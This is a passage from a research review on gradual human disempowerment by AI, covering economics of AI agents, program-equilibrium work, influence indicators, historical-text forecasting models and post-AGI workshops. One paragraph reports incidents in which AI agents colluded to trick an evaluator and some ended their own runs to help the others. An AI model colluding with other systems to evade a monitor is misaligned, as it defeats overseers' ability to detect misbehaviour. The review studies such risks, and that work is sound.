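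This mechanism gives people influence without requiring them to have a job. It works only if agents cannot buy credits with ordinary money, because otherwise the banker could outbid her. Tomasev and colleagues call a market more "permeable" the more closely it is connected to the human economy, and they expect the markets now emerging to be highly permeable. Someone would also have to keep issuing equal budgets, which again raises the question of why a government would do this for people whose work it no longer needed.

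*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys open questions for economists about markets in which AI agents trade, including which institutions would make them work. A shop that sells to an AI agent needs to know whom to pursue if the agent does not pay, so a register linking agents to their owners would help. Lawmakers could go further and make agents legal persons, with assets from which a court could order compensation. That would make agents more reliable trading partners, but it would also let machines become property owners, one of the few roles that the law can reserve for people.

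### Cooperation among machines and a place for people

Most of this research is about getting AI systems to cooperate, but their cooperation does not give anyone a reason to include people. If every agent obeys an owner, better cooperation may benefit the owners, but if machines trade mainly for themselves, it may only make their economy run more smoothly without people.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly argues that competition among AI systems raises the price of what people supply but does not create a need for it. Suppose the law requires a human signature on each shipment, and the signature is worth $1,000 to an AI firm. If several firms compete for the only person who can sign, they will bid the price up to nearly $1,000. If the law changes and a signature becomes worthless, she will earn nothing, however many firms there are.

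AI systems that care about people would not necessarily solve this. The same paper finds that when several systems care about people to different degrees, each gives to people only after every system that cares more has given all it has. Adding systems that care a little may therefore not increase what people receive.

Other researchers have asked directly which places in the economy people could keep. Restrepo's supplementary work and Chassang's boycotts are two answers, and Cai and colleagues describe a third, in which people trade among themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) names three roles for people: checking and vouching for the work of AI agents, deciding between conflicting values, and working on problems so new that nobody can estimate the odds. The paper calls all three precarious, because automation erodes the experience they require. It also finds that firms can profit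 from using unchecked AI work. If so, checking is not yet a human-compatible equilibrium, because a firm gains by removing the checker.

None of this work uses program equilibrium, ARCHES's method, to find a role for people. The economic research addresses ARCHES's question with models of wages, trade and growth, and the research on programs does not include people.

### How tractable is the equilibrium framing?

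Defenders of the equilibrium framing can point to problems that are precise enough to settle. Researchers worked out what DUPOC does against CUPOD and corrected an error that had stood for four years. Their proofs run to about 159,000 computer-checked lines, most of which AI agents wrote in about two months. Glass worked alone and needed only a few hundred decisions from a language model. Few areas of AI safety do better on how much a small team can do in a year or two and on whether proof or data can show that an answer is wrong.

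Defenders also answer the complaint that these are toy games. Critch and colleagues argue that designers who cannot predict a single round between two short programs are not ready to predict what happens when companies run on software. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that regulators can more easily inspect and test agents that act through readable code than agents whose reasons are hidden in a neural network.

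Even if these results are correct, they may not help people. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* treats cooperation among AI systems as a danger because many safety methods rely on one AI system to report another's misbehaviour, and they fail if the two cooperate. The paper cites incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for the others. In its experiments with eight simple programs, every simulated population reached complete cooperation under full transparency, and cooperation generally fell as the programs had less information about each other.

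Based on these results, developers could limit what AI agents can find out about one another. Such limits might also help people by making machines harder to trust, whereas ARCHES aimed to make people easier to trust. In the earlier example, a person had to accept 1.8 less per deal because the firm found a machine easier to verify. If the firm could see less of the machine's workings and trusted it no more than her, her disadvantage would disappear. But the firm would lose 1.8 on every deal with a machine, so it would have a reason to get around the limit.

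The framing does worst on whether a result could change what firms or governments do about human roles. No employer could use the theorems to decide whether to keep a worker, and no regulator could use them to choose which jobs to protect. The question is also not fully well posed once a person is involved, because ARCHES does not specify how accurately the model must predict that person or whether the payoffs should include their wages. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same arrangement counts as a human-compatible equilibrium.

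A small team could afford to run an experiment that nobody has tried. The team would recruit 200 volunteers to play 20 rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an AI system that cooperates if a model of the volunteer, based on her earlier choices, predicts that she will cooperate. The volunteers would be told how the system works. At 50 cents a point and an average of 2 points a round, payments would come to $4,000. If volunteers defected in one out of every 20 rounds in which the system cooperated, its owner would average 1.9 points in those rounds instead of 2, and a person would have to bring at least 0.1 points of extra value per round to be as good a partner as a reliable program. The experiment would measure how much extra value people need to bring in one game, but it would not identify a job in which they can bring that much.

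## What research on gradual disempowerment has produced since 2025

If competition removes human influence, researchers need ways to detect and stop the loss. Kulveit and colleagues suggested ways to do both in 2025, but admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan. Most work since then has focused on defining the problem, measuring it and debating remedies.

### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people and AI systems have in the economy, culture and politics, and to identify warning signs. They also want to limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenues and encouraging norms that favour human decisions. They suggest strengthening people's influence through more robust democratic procedures, AI systems people can understand, and AI delegates that represent people's interests and remain competitive.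 Their most ambitious proposal is research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems in line with human values.

They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will look for ways around them and the limits need international coordination to work. Both problems get worse as AI improves. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every business loan. Most banks will probably comply if dropping the approvals would save them 2 per cent of their costs. But if it would save 30 per cent, a bank has a strong reason to move the work abroad, hire people to sign without reading, or lobby against the law, and foreign banks without the rule can offer much cheaper loans.

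A stopgap may still be worthwhile because people keep their jobs and bargaining power while it lasts. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses a similar argument about timing to support a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But it accepts that a state funded by AI taxes would lose that incentive, much as some oil states have. Passing the tax early would help only if the law were hard to repeal later.

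### A list of projects

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, published a list of projects for other researchers. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours and offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans. He had received seven at his last count.

Douglas also thought some readers had wrongly taken the paper to be mainly about competition. Technology can lead people to harm themselves, as some drugs do, even when nobody gains a competitive advantage from it. Someone who gives up her friends for an AI companion loses influence over her own life even if the company that makes it has no rivals. If Douglas is right, reducing competition would solve only part of the problem.

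He most wished he had time to develop indicators of disempowerment. A researcher would choose features of society that show who has influence, find ways to measure them, and work out how governments could act on the measurements without making them meaningless. A good indicator would fall when people lost influence, but not when they merely used more AI.

Another project would study when property rights, which many economic models take for granted, have broken down in the past, and build a model in which they can break down. The model would be useful if it identified the conditions under which owners lose control and those conditions fitted historical cases not used to build it. Millidge's comparison of today's capital owners with the feudal aristocracy provides some of the history, but no formal model.

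Douglas also suggested simulating societies of hundreds of AI agents to see which ideas spread and whether groups can escape bad equilibria. A researcher might compare groups that can make binding agreements with groups that cannot. If the agreements helped across several models and games, they would be worth trying elsewhere. Chassang's simulation of AI farmers, which compared different sets of principles, is close to what Douglas proposed.

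A fourth project would develop tests for teams of people and AI systems, to give developers a reason to build systems that work well with people. The tests would succeed if developers used them and their systems became better partners. One obstacle is cost. If each version of a model needed 50 volunteers for two hours at $30 an hour, testing it would cost $3,000, and a developer might have hundreds of versions to compare. Workshop Labs, which Duvenaud mentioned in his interview with Wiblin, has the related aim of extending the period in which people add value to AI, by letting them create and own digital "clones" of their expertise.

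### Measuring influence

More work has gone into indicators than into any other area. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects figures and news about AI's role in the economy, culture and society. *Who's in Charge?* measured how often conversations with an AI system could weaken a person's judgment. Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 about a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people were losing. A search for the index by name found no published version, though one may exist under another name.

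*Memetic Capture* (2026) contains a more detailed proposal, the Cultural Human Influence Index. For a given country, it combines four numbers:

- the share of widely consumed cultural works that people mainly created
- the share of decisions about what audiences see that people made
- how much people interact with one another rather than with AI
- how diverse AI-generated and AI-selected culture is, compared with what people in that country produce

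The index is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that add up to 1, so it can conceal a loss of influence. If the four numbers are 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 and the weights are equal, the index is 0.6. If AI systems then take over most decisions about what people see, the second number might fall to 0.1. The index would stay at 0.6 if the AI systems' selections became more varied and the fourth number rose to 0.9. Each country would also choose its own weights, which would make countries hard to compare and let a government give little weight to whatever was getting worse. Publishing the four numbers separately would avoid both problems.

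Many proposed measures have a more basic weakness, according to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, because they track how much people use AI without distinguishing uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. The post suggests interviewing users, sending overseers mistakes they should notice, and testing whether people can predict what a system will do.

The last of these could help with the earlier example of the benefits official who signs 400 decisions a day. Researchers could show her 100 new applications and ask which ones the AI system would approve. Guessing would get about 50 right, so if she predicted 95 correctly in the first year and 60 in the third, she would have lost most of her comprehension of the system. This would be better evidence than the number of decisions the system drafted. It would not show whether applicants were worse off, since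 the system could have become harder to predict by getting better than the official at recognising disabilities.

### Forecasting with old text

Duvenaud is also working on a way to test long-range forecasts. A prediction that people will lose influence by 2060 can't be checked for decades, but researchers can train a language model only on text from before a certain date, ask it about the years that followed, and compare its answers with what happened. If such models forecast well, people might have more reason to trust current models' forecasts about the effects of AI policies.

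In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described a model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* and measured how surprising the text was to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is an early test rather than a forecast. Descriptions of later events contain unfamiliar words and names, so they could be surprising even to a model that predicted social change well.

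Some later information had also leaked into the training text. An earlier version of the model had picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Even a small leak could be mistaken for foresight. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about the period after 1930, taking 20 answers from leaked text and guessing the rest. It will get about 60 right, a score that guessing alone would reach only about 3 per cent of the time.

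Better training text is hard to get. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on old books transcribed by conventional software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

Other groups are building similar models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, including a family with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946 and others with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers. They did worse than commercial models at writing their own answers, and no model was fully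 persuasive.

Even with better models, researchers would have little history for testing long-range forecasts. The years from 1900 to 2020 contain only four separate 30-year periods, and one world war or depression can affect every country in a period. Researchers also cannot check what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted. The method is therefore more promising for forecasts a few years ahead, which researchers can test many times, than for the slow changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

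### Would a personal AI representative help?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought people concerned about gradual disempowerment were prioritizing the wrong remedies, and he preferred three others. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), which he wrote in about an hour and a half, he doubted that the loss of work would disempower everyone, but thought power might well become concentrated in a small group.

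The first would require AI companies to give outsiders enough access to retrain their models. A trade union, for example, could then offer its members a version of a leading model that served them rather than the company that built it. Greenblatt also wanted everyone to have a capable, aligned AI representative. It could warn people if a company was escaping its shareholders' control, and it could invest their money as effectively as their competitors did, which is the idea behind Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. Greenblatt's third measure was to make the public more aware of what AI can do, so that people could negotiate while they still had power.

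Douglas had recommended helping people and AI systems work together. Greenblatt gave this low priority, since businesses already have a huge incentive to do it and he thought it might speed up AI development. Douglas replied that it would be valuable to extend the period in which people and AI together outperform AI alone, because that period is a particularly good time to act. Greenblatt expected any extension to be very small. He also thought that theories of how to align a whole civilisation were hard to develop, and that aligned AI advisers could work on them later.

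The 2025 paper had recommended something similar to the proposed AI representatives. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) agreed that representatives would help but argued that they would not be enough. Companies and governments would have them too, and could afford more powerful ones. At present, a person in a dispute with a large company faces other people, whom she may be able to outsmart. If the company runs a much stronger AI system than hers, she will probably lose. A company's systems could also share information and follow one strategy, whereas individuals' systems would have to reconcile the goals of many people. Kulveit concluded that people would also need a state that aimed to empower its citizens.

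A company's advantage matters more when extra computing power helps more. Suppose a customer spends $1 on AI for a dispute and the company spends $100, and the odds against her are 100^r to 1, where r measures how much extra computing power helps. If r is 1, she wins about 1 per cent of the time. If r is 0.5, she wins about 9 per cent of the time, and if r is 0.1, about 39 per cent. Representatives would help her much more in the last case than in the first.

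A small team could investigate this by having unequal AI systems argue or bargain with each other. About 50 simulated disputes would be enough to distinguish a 9 per cent success rate from a 39 per cent one, though other models or kinds of dispute might give different results. Kulveit's research group had begun experiments on bargaining between AI systems, but by June 2025 it had cut them back to almost nothing because it lacked money for engineering and computing.

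Another objection to Greenblatt's proposal, raised by one reader, was that as long as AI is fairly weak, skilled and wealthy people will use it more effectively than everyone else, and by the time it is strong enough to make up for the difference, most people will already have lost their power. Another reader replied that those in power compete with one another, so some might support laws that helped ordinary people. Duvenaud is less hopeful, and told Wiblin that governments were unlikely to let citizens have AI systems powerful enough to organise effective protests.

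### Three workshops and no plan

Some of the 2025 authors also began organising workshops on what happens after AI surpasses human abilities. The first, on July 14, 2025, was called "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria". In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers hoped to learn which roles people could play and which positive equilibria were stable, "if any". This is close to the question Critch and Krueger asked in ARCHES. The organisers also asked whether aligning individual AI systems with individual people could solve global coordination problems, and what evidence would show which path the world was on.

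Two talks that day disagreed on whether competition makes states treat their citizens badly, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition sometimes pushes states to reduce protections for their own people. Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that citizens' welfare can survive in equilibrium under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. One possible reason is that two states can watch each other and respond in kind more easily than 20 can. Historians could check whether the number of rivals matters by comparing past contests between states.

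In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. The best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He hoped the workshop would show people that there was "still basically no plan", but feared it would make experts look as if they had the situation under control. He also wished the organisers had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses.

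The second workshop took place in San Diego on December 3, 2025. In their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, the organisers asked participants to assume that people could control or align advanced AI, and then consider what would happen next. One participant wrote afterwards that nobody had good answers, but that people were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the problem. Another thought there had been fairly little specific discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it was nobody's job to think about them.

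Participants learned how expensive a worldwide basic income would be. Paying 8 billion people $10 a day would cost about $29 trillion a year, or about 30 per cent of the world's output in 2021 at market prices. If AI made the economy ten times larger, that share would fall to about 3 per cent. The payments would therefore be hardest to afford during the transition, when people who had just lost their jobs might need them most.

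The third workshop returned to the name "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria". *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) announced that it would be held in Berkeley on May 23 and 24, 2026, and would address whether any equilibria preserve human values that give no competitive advantage. Critch and Krueger, who wrote ARCHES, were both on the programme, Critch on "Schelling Goodness" and Krueger on how to pause AGI development. A pause would keep people in their roles by delaying the systems that could replace them, so it would not depend on finding a stable role for people alongside those systems.

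### How tractable is the problem?

80,000 Hours recommends that researchers work on the problem, but does not claim to know how they could solve it. It is very uncertain about how likely the scenarios are, and says one reason someone might work on something else is that there may be no good solutions. It suggests that people with backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science could contribute, as well as machine learning researchers.

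This breadth is one of the strongest arguments for the field. A historian can study how rulers treated people they no longer needed, while an economist measures who receives the income from AI. Defenders can also point to trends that are already measurable and results that governments could use. For example, if Utah's officials learned that physicians who reviewed prescriptions once a month missed most planted errors, the state could change the review schedule.

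The general claim is much less clearly defined than these smaller questions. Kulveit and colleagues do not specify how much influence people would have to lose, over which decisions, or by when. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, defining doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values. People could still disagree in 2100 about whether that had happened.

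Warnings could also change the outcome they predict. *Why do we need social singularity?* compares this to a bank that fails because depositors withdraw their money after hearing that it will fail. A warning about AI might instead prevent the predicted outcome, for example by leading governments to protect human review. A forecast that review would disappear would then be wrong, even though the competitive pressure was real. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by saying in advance what they expect with and without such protection.

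*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes the idea more broadly, as a useful way to think about other risks rather than an important risk itself. The post argues that the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people with most of the power. It estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes. It also criticizes the paper as too abstract for readers to judge how strong the harmful incentives would be. These objections would not make research on concentrated power less useful, since most people would also lose their influence if a few held most of the power.

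The same post argues that people could deal with the problem later, when they would understand it better and have more capable AI to help. That is a good reason to postpone a complete theory of how to align a civilisation, but not to postpone measurement, because nobody will be able to go back to 2026 and test how well officials understood the systems they were supervising. If people lose influence gradually, they may also have less power to act on what they learn later.

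Small teams can therefore make progress on parts of the problem now, such as by testing human reviewers and running experiments on bargaining between unequal AI systems. Data could show that the predictions in such studies were wrong, and the results could inform particular decisions. The larger claim, that competition will end human influence, does not yet meet the same standard. The published work so far is mostly arguments, proposals and discussions. *Who's in Charge?* is the main exception, and it relied on user conversations that few researchers outside an AI company could have obtained.

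Acting on the results may be harder than obtaining them. A country can test its own officials, publish the findings and hire more reviewers without anyone else's agreement, but it cannot stop foreign firms or armies from removing people from decisions. If that put pressure on its own firms and armies to do the same, it would need the kind of international agreement that Kulveit and colleagues doubt governments can rely on.
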